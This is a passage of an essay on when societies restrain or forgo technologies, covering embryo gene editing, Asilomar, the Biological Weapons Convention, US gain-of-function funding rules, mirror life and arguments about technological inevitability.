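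In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene-therapy scientists and companies asked for a ten-year ban on inherited gene editing. Their members' treatments make genetic changes that patients' children will not inherit, but they have good reason to fear that another scandal over gene-edited babies would damage their own field. That fear helps explain why an industry would ask for a ban on something related to its own work, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

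### More precise editing, and companies that want to sell it

Part of the case for waiting was that CRISPR-Cas9 cuts both strands of DNA, and embryos repair such cuts badly and can lose an entire chromosome. A newer method, base editing, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. In June 2026, two teams described experiments with it on human embryos.

To understand early development, Kathy Niakan's team at the University of Cambridge used base editing to switch off a gene called NANOG in embryos. Without it, the embryos could not form the cells that become the body, though they could still form those that become the placenta. The team grew the embryos for no more than six and a half days.

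Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University tested embryo editing on two well-studied genes, one of which affects cholesterol. The embryos repaired single-strand damage well but double-strand breaks much less reliably, according to IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026). In *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks*, Hurt (2026) explains that the team also got better results by putting the editor into the embryo as a ready-made protein, because the messenger RNA used in earlier work harmed embryos.

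Both teams still altered some genes unintentionally. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, reports that some embryos were also mosaics, in which only some cells carried the intended edit. Mosaicism is a particular problem for a clinic because a doctor who tests a few cells cannot be sure what the others contain. Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* concludes that the risks "currently preclude" use in patients.

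Investors are less discouraged. Preventive, a San Francisco company, has raised nearly $30 million from backers including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. Two other start-ups have closed, one for lack of money and the other after its founders disagreed about where to operate. Cathy Tie, one of those founders, has since started Origin Genomics in New York. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes how Origin tests its gene editors on stem cells taken from donated embryos with inherited diseases.

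The US government does not pay for research on human embryos, so private donors and companies decide much of what American scientists study in this field. Zimmer (2026) reports that Nucleus Genomics, which sells genetic screening of embryos, will support the next stage of Egli's research. Nucleus hopes to sell embryo editing eventually. The funding limit was meant to keep the state out of embryo research, but it has also given more influence to a company with a commercial interest in the result.

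### Objections that better methods could remove

Most official bans rely on safety, the one objection nearly everyone shares. Scientists are working to remove that objection, though they may never do so completely. Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist at the University of Chicago, told Hunt that a pregnancy cannot be tested without "an actual pregnancy and a child". The same was true of IVF before Louise Brown was born, but few people now think her doctors should have waited for certainty. With enough evidence from animals and embryos, the remaining risk could become small enough to accept when treating a terrible disease.

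For most couples the benefit would be small too, because clinics can already test IVF embryos and choose a healthy one. If both parents carry one copy of a gene for cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a one in four chance of having the disease. With four embryos, the chance that all are affected is

(1/4)⁴ = 1/256, or about 0.4%.

Editing would mainly help couples whose embryos are all affected, as when both partners have sickle cell disease, and couples who produce very few embryos. Other couples could usually select an unaffected embryo, so a small risk to the child is harder to justify than it would be if editing were the only way to avoid the disease.

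Better gene-editing methods would not remove the objection that editing could increase inequality, and might strengthen it, because an edit gives an advantage only if it works. If parents could safely buy their children higher intelligence, rich families could add a biological advantage to their financial one. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a gathering of about 100 people near Berkeley where speakers and guests discussed engineering smarter and stronger children, so the fear has some basis. But a government could reduce the inequality, and perhaps answer the objection, by banning private sales or paying for everyone's treatment.

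No one can obtain consent to inherited gene editing from a person who does not exist yet. The usual reply is that parents make many irreversible choices for their children, including the choice to have them. Presuming consent seems safe for an edit that prevents Tay-Sachs disease, which kills in early childhood, because almost anyone would agree to be spared it. It is much less safe for an edit that makes a child taller, or lowers a risk of heart disease that drugs may soon treat. Descendants several generations later may have different needs, although they might also be able to reverse the edit. The consent objection therefore supports limiting editing to severe diseases better than it supports a total ban.

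The objection on the child's behalf has more force against gene editing than against cloning. A cloned child who complained about her origins would not otherwise have existed. Editing usually changes an embryo that could have developed without the edit, so if the edit goes wrong, it makes a particular person worse off.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics accepted in 2018 that inherited editing could be permissible. The Nuffield Foundation's *Heritable genome editing* summarises the Council's two main principles: an edit should serve the future person's welfare, and it should not increase disadvantage or division in society. The Council also wanted safety research, public debate and case-by-case licensing first, so a safe method alone would not be enough.

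People who would object to a method even if it were safe often argue from safety anyway, because that argument wins more allies. But those allies may stop supporting a ban once the method is safe. Zoloth thinks safety alone justifies a ban for the time being, but she also fears a society in which rich parents select their children's traits. If she argued only from safety, she would have no case for a ban once experiments showed the method was safe.

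### Acemoglu's case against a simple ban

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) shares the worry about inequality but doubts that a ban is the right response. He points out that parents already shape their children's bodies through vaccines and operations, and asks whether editing in immunity to smallpox would be so different from vaccinating against it. Acemoglu worries that the consequences are unknown and that only the privileged are likely to benefit. He Jiankui's edit illustrates the first concern, because disabling CCR5 appears to make people more vulnerable to West Nile virus and influenza.

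Acemoglu would therefore require stricter tests than those for drugs and vaccines. He would also forbid private sales and make every approved edit available to everyone as a public-health measure. He thinks respected academies and regulators could manage this, and cites the "hard line" that the 2015 summit took against germline editing, although the summit left a way for it to go ahead. He thinks AI is harder to govern because it has no equivalent institutions.

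The comparison with vaccines is weak in an important respect, because a government that discovers a problem with a vaccine can stop giving it, and nobody inherits the effects of the doses already given. Equal access would also be hard to provide. Ellen Wright Clayton, a professor of law and health policy at Vanderbilt University, told Hurt that the United States will not spend two to four million dollars a person to cure everyone with sickle cell disease. Editing an embryo might cost far less. But even if one country provided it fairly, its richest citizens could buy enhancements in another.

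Defenders of a ban can also argue that approving treatments would create an industry with an interest in selling enhancements. The New Atlantis' *Take No for an Answer on Genetic Engineering* argues that the public has already rejected designer babies and that scientists should accept this. Public opposition is now less clear, since a 2026 survey found majority support in Britain, the Netherlands and Spain for some use of gene editing in embryos.

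Acemoglu's policy is closer to a ban than he suggests. No government could meet his conditions today, so for now his policy would forbid the same pregnancies as a ban. But it would give investors much less reason to fund a safe method than a ban based only on safety would. The first company to show that editing is safe could expect customers under a safety-based ban, but Acemoglu's rules would stop it from selling to private buyers.

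## Research restricted because it is dangerous: from Asilomar to mirror life

People restrict research on microbes because an organism might escape from a laboratory or become a weapon, not because they think a bacterium has a right to life. They ought therefore to relax or tighten the rules in response to evidence about the danger. They did so in the 1970s for experiments that moved genes between species. But the United States has repeatedly changed its rules for research on dangerous pathogens while scientists still disagree about the size of the risk.

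### A letter asking scientists to stop

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and have bacteria copy the result, called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with genes from a tumour virus. Robert Pollack, a colleague at Cold Spring Harbor, worried that the genes might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put them there, but he stopped because he could not be sure he and his staff were safe. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* adds that many people adopting the new methods were biochemists, who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and were not used to a microbiologist's precautions.

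In July 1974 *Science* published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in which Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The halt would last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to stop the molecules from spreading, and an international meeting would review the matter early the next year. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

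Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine they all complied. It helped that few laboratories could yet do the work, and that the signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had done the most to develop the method and had much to lose by waiting.

### Containment matched to risk

About 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Over four days the scientists agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume under safeguards.

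In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out the principle that the barriers around an experiment should match its estimated risk as closely as possible. They described four levels of containment, from lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench to airlocks, showers and incinerated exhaust air. Participants also realised that they could breed bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. This probably made agreement much easier, because it let scientists reduce the danger without giving up the experiment.

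They continued to defer some work, including experiments with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and with genes for toxins. For the rest, they expected to start with strict standards and relax them as they learned more.

NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in July 1976. Some experiments required a strain of *E. coli* so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For others, scientists also had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

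Congress considered several bills to regulate the research and passed none. NIH relied on committees at each university and on its power to withhold funding, since it paid for most of the research, but this left gaps. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco cloned the rat gene for insulin using a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They said they had destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved piece, and the public learned about the original experiment months later from a journalist at *Science*. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, had already decided not to rely on NIH alone. It halted the riskier experiments for several months in 1976 and then passed a local law.

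None of this caused harm. Most biologists soon concluded from experience that the dangers were minimal, and by the early 1980s NIH had exempted most experiments from its guidelines.

### Restraint, or a pause on the way to permission

The 1974 moratorium was a very small example of forgoing a technology. It stopped two kinds of experiment for seven months, and by 1982 people with diabetes could buy human insulin made by bacteria. The pause won the public's trust, and a cynic might say that the scientists wanted only that and never intended to give anything up. Berg later suggested that early caution had helped the technology succeed.

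But Berg's group had announced in advance the conditions for ending the moratorium, and scientists went on deferring the most dangerous experiments after the meeting. This case doesn't show whether they would have accepted a 20-year halt, because the danger turned out to be small and they never had to.

Other critics thought the scientists had defined the problem too narrowly. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the deliberate alteration of human genes off the agenda. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology*, the researchers' specific concern quickly came to stand for a range of political, social and even spiritual worries. Laboratory containment did not address the unease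 some citizens felt about anyone redesigning living things.

The narrow agenda is partly defensible. Nobody could have settled the ethics of altering human genes in four days, and people are still arguing about it 50 years later. A meeting that tried would probably have produced no safety rules. Leaving out weapons is harder to excuse, because Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was setting up a secret programme to apply the same methods to weapons.

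### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which should have prevented the Soviet programme, came into force a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union was one of its three sponsors. President Nixon had ended the American germ-weapons programme in 1969.

The Convention bans biological agents only in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification, so whether an activity is allowed depends on its purpose. A state may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and much of the process can involve the same equipment and bacteria. The Convention does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

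In the early 1970s the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them working on weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether to believe them. The truth came out mainly because people who knew about the programme revealed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

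Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The Americans had in fact stopped, but without inspections they had no good way to prove it. A ban that nobody can check therefore lets cheaters hide and gives honest members no way to reassure suspicious ones.

Governments spent six years negotiating a system of inspections, until the Bush administration rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. This objection is serious for a small laboratory, which could clear away the evidence in a day, but much weaker for a programme the size of the Soviet one. The treaty still achieved something, because the United States and Britain kept to it and no government now openly claims a right to such weapons. But many generals had always doubted that germ weapons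 were useful, so governments that complied may have given up little.

### Public money for research on dangerous pathogens

The next dispute concerned research with peaceful aims. In 2011, two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, made a strain of bird flu spread more easily between mammals, hoping to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. Critics warned that an accident with the new virus could start one. In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year.

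In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the White House stopped new federal funding for work likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. NIH identified 21 affected projects and later exempted about half of them. The pause ended in December 2017, after the health department had designed a panel to weigh the risks and benefits of each project, although nobody had shown that the research was safer than critics feared. The panel went on to review very few projects because the funding agencies seldom referred any to it.

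A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. He also told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reports that he suggested such work may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, a claim scientists still dispute.

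Officials missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the new policy, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The policy appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late. Researchers whose projects NIH had suspended in 2025 were waiting throughout, and 40 projects remained suspended in September, according to Huxiu, a Chinese news site. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

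*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Earlier policies applied mostly to listed pathogens or to those that might cause a pandemic, but this one covers every biological agent. It bars federal funding for research that seeks, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes with serious consequences for society. These include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or better at escaping immunity, and bringing back an extinct one. If research "could potentially" have such an outcome, an independent body must first confirm that the research falls outside the ban.

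Researchers judge their own projects first and certify the result in writing. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the projects whose leaders judge them harmless. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly produces something forbidden must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

How the policy applies depends heavily on the difference between a "substantial risk" and a result that "could potentially" happen, and two careful experts could easily disagree about it. The policy also tells reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, even though it describes the forbidden research as unacceptable under any circumstances. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, told Huxiu's source, the magazine *科技导报*, that the policy could turn out either too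 lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. That motive is hard to prove, but the policy will probably have that effect, because a scientist who can lose five years of funding for a misjudgement will avoid any work close to what is forbidden.

Like the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, the policy limits only what the government pays for. Universities that receive federal money for the life sciences must report any such work they do with private funds, but a company without federal grants is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. According to the policy, stopping all of this research would take a new law. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to complete their guidance. The suspensions of 2025 remain in force until that guidance is complete and the independent body is working.

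A footnote extends the funding ban to mirror organisms, which nobody has yet made.

### Why scientists turned against mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. Chemists can make the opposite versions of some of these molecules, which are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed molecules. Evolution could never produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all of these molecules at once.

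Some scientists hoped to build a mirror cell. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave three million dollars to a team that planned to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. In December 2024, two of the biochemists who had hoped to help create mirror life, Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, were among 38 scientists from nine countries who wrote in *Science* that nobody should create it.

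Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) write in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that most of them doubted the danger at first. They changed their minds because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. A mirror bacterium might therefore go unnoticed in people, animals and plants, and multiply until it killed them. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it, so it could spread through soil and water like an invasive species.

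They argue that a weakened strain of the kind agreed at Asilomar would not be secure, because once somebody had built a harmless mirror bacterium, somebody else could remove the safeguards fairly easily. Doctors might develop mirror antibiotics for people, but no one could treat every wild plant and animal. The benefits of making mirror bacteria would also be small, because chemists can already make mirror molecules without a living cell.

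Adamala and colleagues therefore recommend that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to support attempts. They would also prevent anyone from making certain large components, such as a complete mirror genome, but would place no new restrictions on most research with mirror molecules.

The condition for lifting the restriction is hard to meet. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that some of the feared effects cannot be confirmed without making the organism. Experiments with mirror molecules could still test whether immune systems respond to them better than expected. If they do, the case for a ban would weaken without anyone having to make the organism.

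### What governments and scientific bodies have done since

In February 2025, at a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement with much the same condition. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and ambition. The following month, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to agree on limits.

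Unlike the American funding ban, these statements are not binding, and no law or treaty forbids a privately funded laboratory from trying to create mirror life. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that American officials start work on legislation and treaties now, in parallel, because both take so long.

For now, the restraint depends mainly on the scientists. Adamala has said that virtually everyone in the small community interested in building mirror cells has agreed not to, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. A columnist in Mint, who offers five conditions to explain the halt, writes that it has held so far. These researchers made a real sacrifice by giving up a project that some of them had worked on for years. But the halt has not yet faced anyone able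 to break it. In 2024 Adamala and colleagues estimated that the ability to make a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

### Objections to stopping so early

Ting Zhu, a chemical biologist at Westlake University in Hangzhou, agrees that nobody should create organisms that endanger health or the environment, but he objects to restricting basic research over a danger so remote. Zhu (2025) reports that his group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and that it has been trying since 2016 to build a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine with which cells make proteins. He argues that if governments restricted research over dangers this distant, they would also have to restrict much of chemistry, physics and computer science. He adds that immune systems might react more strongly to a real mirror bacterium than experiments with mirror proteins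 suggest, because the bacterium would contain sugar-based molecules whose handedness is less uniform than that of proteins.

The two sides come closest to direct conflict over the mirror ribosome. Zhu thinks it would greatly speed up drug discovery, while the World Health Organization notes that some scientists regard it as a red line. A ban would end a project Zhu has worked on for a decade. That work gives him an interest in the outcome, but it also makes him one of the few people who know how hard the chemistry is.

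Zhu proposes waiting for a checkpoint, the first time anyone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. He thinks governments would still have time to act then, because building the mirror version from scratch would be much harder. Within a year of his article, researchers at the University of Minnesota had built SpudCell, a synthetic cell that can copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The Straits Times does not count it as alive, and it probably falls short of Zhu's checkpoint. But scientists got close sooner than his account of the obstacles suggested, and they could argue for years about whether a given cell has passed it.

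Another reason not to delay is that mirror cells are unusually easy to forbid now, while few people have money or careers at stake in them. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told The Biologist he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not already imposed a moratorium. But a speaker at a workshop held by the American National Academies thought it premature even to choose measures for reducing the risk.

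Much of this disagreement disappears if the ban is narrow. Experts who met in London in January 2025 wanted a clear distinction between mirror components and anything able to copy itself, according to the UK government's *Mirror life* (2025). Zhu could accept a ban on self-replicating mirror organisms and continue work on his ribosome. But a ban on the last step restricts researchers only when they are almost able to take it. The Straits Times suggests watching researchers more closely as they combine the necessary abilities. This is sensible, but someone would still have to decide when each project had come too close to that step.

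### How the restraints compare

| Restraint | Who decided | What it stopped | How anyone checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Scientists in the field | Two kinds of experiment | Scientists knew what the few capable laboratories were doing | At a meeting planned from the start, which replaced it with safety rules |
| US funding pause, 2014–2017 | The White House | New federal money for some work on three kinds of virus | Through the terms of grants | A review panel replaced it |
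| US funding ban, since 2025 | The president | Federal money for a broad class of research | Researchers' signed statements, with audits planned | Still in force |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Scientists first, then some funders | Work aimed at mirror organisms | Mostly through colleagues | Still in force |
| Biological Weapons Convention, since 1975 | Governments | Developing, making and storing weapons | No inspections | Still in force, though the Soviet Union secretly broke it |

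Recombinant DNA is the only one of these cases in which evidence about the danger decided how long the rules stayed strict. Scientists could study that danger fairly safely by feeding weakened bacteria to animals and seeing whether the bacteria survived. With an enhanced virus or a mirror bacterium, restraint rules out the most informative experiment. Officials therefore have to judge from partial evidence, and a new administration can judge differently, as American virologists have found.

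Scientists imposed restraint quickly in 1974 and 2024, and they knew the work better than any official, but they were also free to lift it. Governments can bind people who disagree, yet the strongest legal commitment in the table, a treaty, had the worst known breach. The Soviet Union broke the treaty because it wanted weapons, whereas hardly anyone badly wants a mirror bacterium. The scientists' halts may therefore have a better record more because few people were tempted to break them than because they were well designed.

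The apparent restraint may also partly reflect how hard violations are to detect. Confidence that nobody is building mirror cells rests on the small number of laboratories with the necessary skills and on what their members tell each other. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed tens of thousands of people, yet outsiders could not be sure of its purpose until one of its directors defected.

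## When a decision to forgo has held

Nobody has yet produced good evidence of a cloned child, though enthusiasts confidently predicted human cloning in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Richard Seed, a physicist who wanted to clone people, said in *Wired* in 1998: "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." By this reasoning, a country that forgoes a technology only leaves it for someone else. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf reviewed the magazine's coverage of cloning from 1997 to 2002 and found the same confidence repeatedly, including in a 2001 cover story that predicted someone would clone a human within 12 months. Karpf thinks enthusiasts call a technology inevitable so that they can discuss when it will arrive and avoid the harder question of whether anyone should want it.

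One failed forecast does not refute the general claim, which usually comes without a deadline.

### A claim that is hard to test

The most careful version is the technological completion conjecture in Bostrom (2009), *The Future of Humanity*. It states that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The reasoning is that general progress keeps making neglected technologies easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough.

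Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to reach. Or people might be able to develop a capability but forgo it forever, even while science in general continued.

The conjecture is much weaker than Seed's claim. It is about having a capability, and Bostrom adds that people who have one may never use it. It also sets no date, so a 200-year ban would be compatible with it, and no evidence of restraint so far could refute it. The conjecture gives a legislator little reason to worry, since a delay of even 50 years would be a great success for most policies.

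In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the bolder claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. They point out that inventors often arrive at the same idea independently. For example, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. This is good evidence that one inventor's refusal seldom matters, but poor evidence about what happens when a whole society objects, because nobody was asking Bell or Gray to stop.

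Barnett and his co-founders concede that human cloning appears to be a counter-example, but reply that only one generation has passed and that cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They therefore make a narrower claim, that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military gains. Their examples are Catholic monarchies' attempts to control the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s. But those governments went on using the technologies themselves while trying to control what other people did with them, so none had forgone them. Nuclear weapons are a better example, although most states still do without them.

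Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, objects that the narrower view is unfalsifiable. Its defenders can say that the advantage was decisive if people develop a technology, and that it cannot have been if they don't. He is right about the danger, but defenders can avoid it by judging the advantage by what well-informed people expected beforehand. The testable claim is then that when capable people expect a technology to bring them large gains soon, one of them will develop it within, say, 20 years. One such technology that everyone left alone for that long would count against the claim, and several would refute it as a general rule.

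### Two collections of counter-examples

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, compiled the larger of two collections, a preliminary list of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology. He warns that many need much further analysis, and summarises some of them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). States began or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

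Some of the explanations are doubtful. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine, but the short range of electric cars is a simpler reason. English investors avoided sawmills because they wrongly believed sawmills were illegal. This is evidence that a ban can work, but weak evidence that anyone had decided to forgo the technology.

Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is. They remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that states broke, but mostly overlook the machines that no one built. According to *Technologies in Decline*, scholars have also studied the rise of technologies far more than their fall. When historians come across an abandoned project, they may assume that it would never have worked.

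AI Impacts, a research group co-founded by Katja Grace, uses a stricter definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because it would harm others or for ethical reasons. This excludes a company that drops a product for fear of losing money.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives a looser list of valuable technologies that people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics. It includes vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The American drug regulator banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Grace infers that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think. She also cites penicillin, since Alexander Fleming noticed the mould's effect in 1928 but nobody seriously tried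 to turn it into a drug until 1939. This example counts against the idea that useful inventions follow quickly once they are possible. It also makes the collections harder to interpret, because a long gap can occur even when nobody is exercising restraint.

Both collections began with a search for cases of restraint. AI Impacts finds candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then investigates the promising ones. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it can't give a success rate, because nobody has counted how many technologies people have seriously tried to forgo. If all 160 of Maas's cases were genuine, the success rate would be 80% with 200 attempts but only 8% with 2,000.

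### Reactors, vaccine trials and sunlight

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that countries which resisted nuclear power gave up between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, along with 1,000 to 10,000 lives, because pollution from other fuels kills people. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and their government closed working reactors. Germany decided to close its reactors in 2011, after the accident at Fukushima. France kept its reactors throughout, so the restraint was by some countries rather than by humanity as a whole.

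The second case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, saving many thousands of lives. Researchers held the first COVID-19 challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Ethics boards had little reason to hurry, because the public would blame them if a volunteer died but not for deaths among people still waiting for a vaccine. Even so, researchers have not forgone these trials altogether, and ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018.

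Solar geoengineering is the most instructive of the three because the restraint is now weakening. The usual proposal is to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the Earth. AI Impacts puts the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the possible benefit at a thousand times as much. Lazard (2026) writes in *Planetary Power* that cooling could begin within months, but climate models give conflicting predictions of rainfall in some regions. If a war or a financial collapse interrupted the spraying after several decades, the warming it had masked would arrive very fast.

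For years climate scientists treated geoengineering as taboo. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* counts only one or two papers a year before 2006, when the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and more than 50 a year by 2009. But when two teams tried to run outdoor experiments in the years after 2010, opposition stopped both.

Governments have added little to this. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity invited countries to consider prohibiting geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, with an exception for small experiments. The invitation is not binding, and SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria* reports that no country has taken it up. In 2022 academics proposed an international agreement never to use the technology, but no country has adopted the proposal. Legislators in 37 American states have proposed bans since 2023, many of them using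 the language of the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory, whose followers think the spraying has already begun. Tennessee and Florida have passed bans, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026).

Restraint has therefore depended mainly on the disapproval of scientists, and some of them have changed their minds as the planet has warmed. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a three-day summit in October that drew more than 250 people. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reports that Stardust, an American-Israeli start-up, had raised $60 million and planned outdoor tests as early as April. Church (2026), in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire*, recounts that in the same month the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium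 on deployment. That call came late, since a moratorium is much easier to ask for before companies have investors to repay.

### Restraint or lack of interest

The main objection to these collections is that many of the cases involve little temptation. A column in the Taipei Times (2025) argues that campaigners have found deep-sea mining relatively easy to stop because nobody has a pressing interest in it, while poorly regulated trawlers keep damaging the same ocean. Other projects failed on their merits. Maas's list of abandoned projects includes the copper needles that the American military put into orbit in the 1960s to reflect radio signals, but communications satellites soon did the job better.

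Two questions help to separate restraint from lack of interest. The first is whether actors who could develop the technology were willing to pay for it, and budgets, prototypes and customers are evidence that they were. The second is whether they stopped for the reason they gave. The timing helps to show this, since work may have stopped when someone raised the moral or safety concern, or only when the results disappointed.

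Italy's decision to close its nuclear reactors is a strong example on both questions. The country had paid for the reactors and was using them, and it closed them after an accident prompted a public vote. South Africa's decision to give up its nuclear weapons is a strong example only on the first. The country built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Its president said that the threat to the country had receded, but some historians suspect that the white government did not want to leave the bombs to its successors.

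The vaccine trials are harder to judge. Society would have gained a great deal from an earlier vaccine, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by selling one a month or two sooner. AI Impacts considers uncertainty about who could capture the value the biggest reason to doubt its own cases.

The lack of any geoengineering deployment is weak evidence of restraint. Several states could probably pay for a full programme, though rogue players are unlikely to take control of the climate, according to the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026). But a state that paid for cooling would share the benefit with the whole world, and the costs of warming are not yet very high. The cancelled experiments are stronger evidence, because the teams wanted to go ahead and opposition stopped them.

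Among the embryo cases, an American team's decision in 2016 passes the test well. The team stopped just short of day 14, though no law required it to.

The test is strict and will miss some real restraint. If a technology is disreputable from the start, nobody builds a prototype or looks for customers, and the record looks the same as if nobody had wanted the technology. AI Impacts observes that an oil executive who paid for geoengineering to protect his business would look like a Bond villain. Executives who foresee that may never ask for a budget. A case that fails the test should therefore count as unexplained, not as proof that restraint played no part.

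### What is said to make restraint last

The columnist in Mint gives five reasons why scientists stopped trying to create mirror bacteria:

- scientists in the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm
- companies had not put capital into the dangerous work
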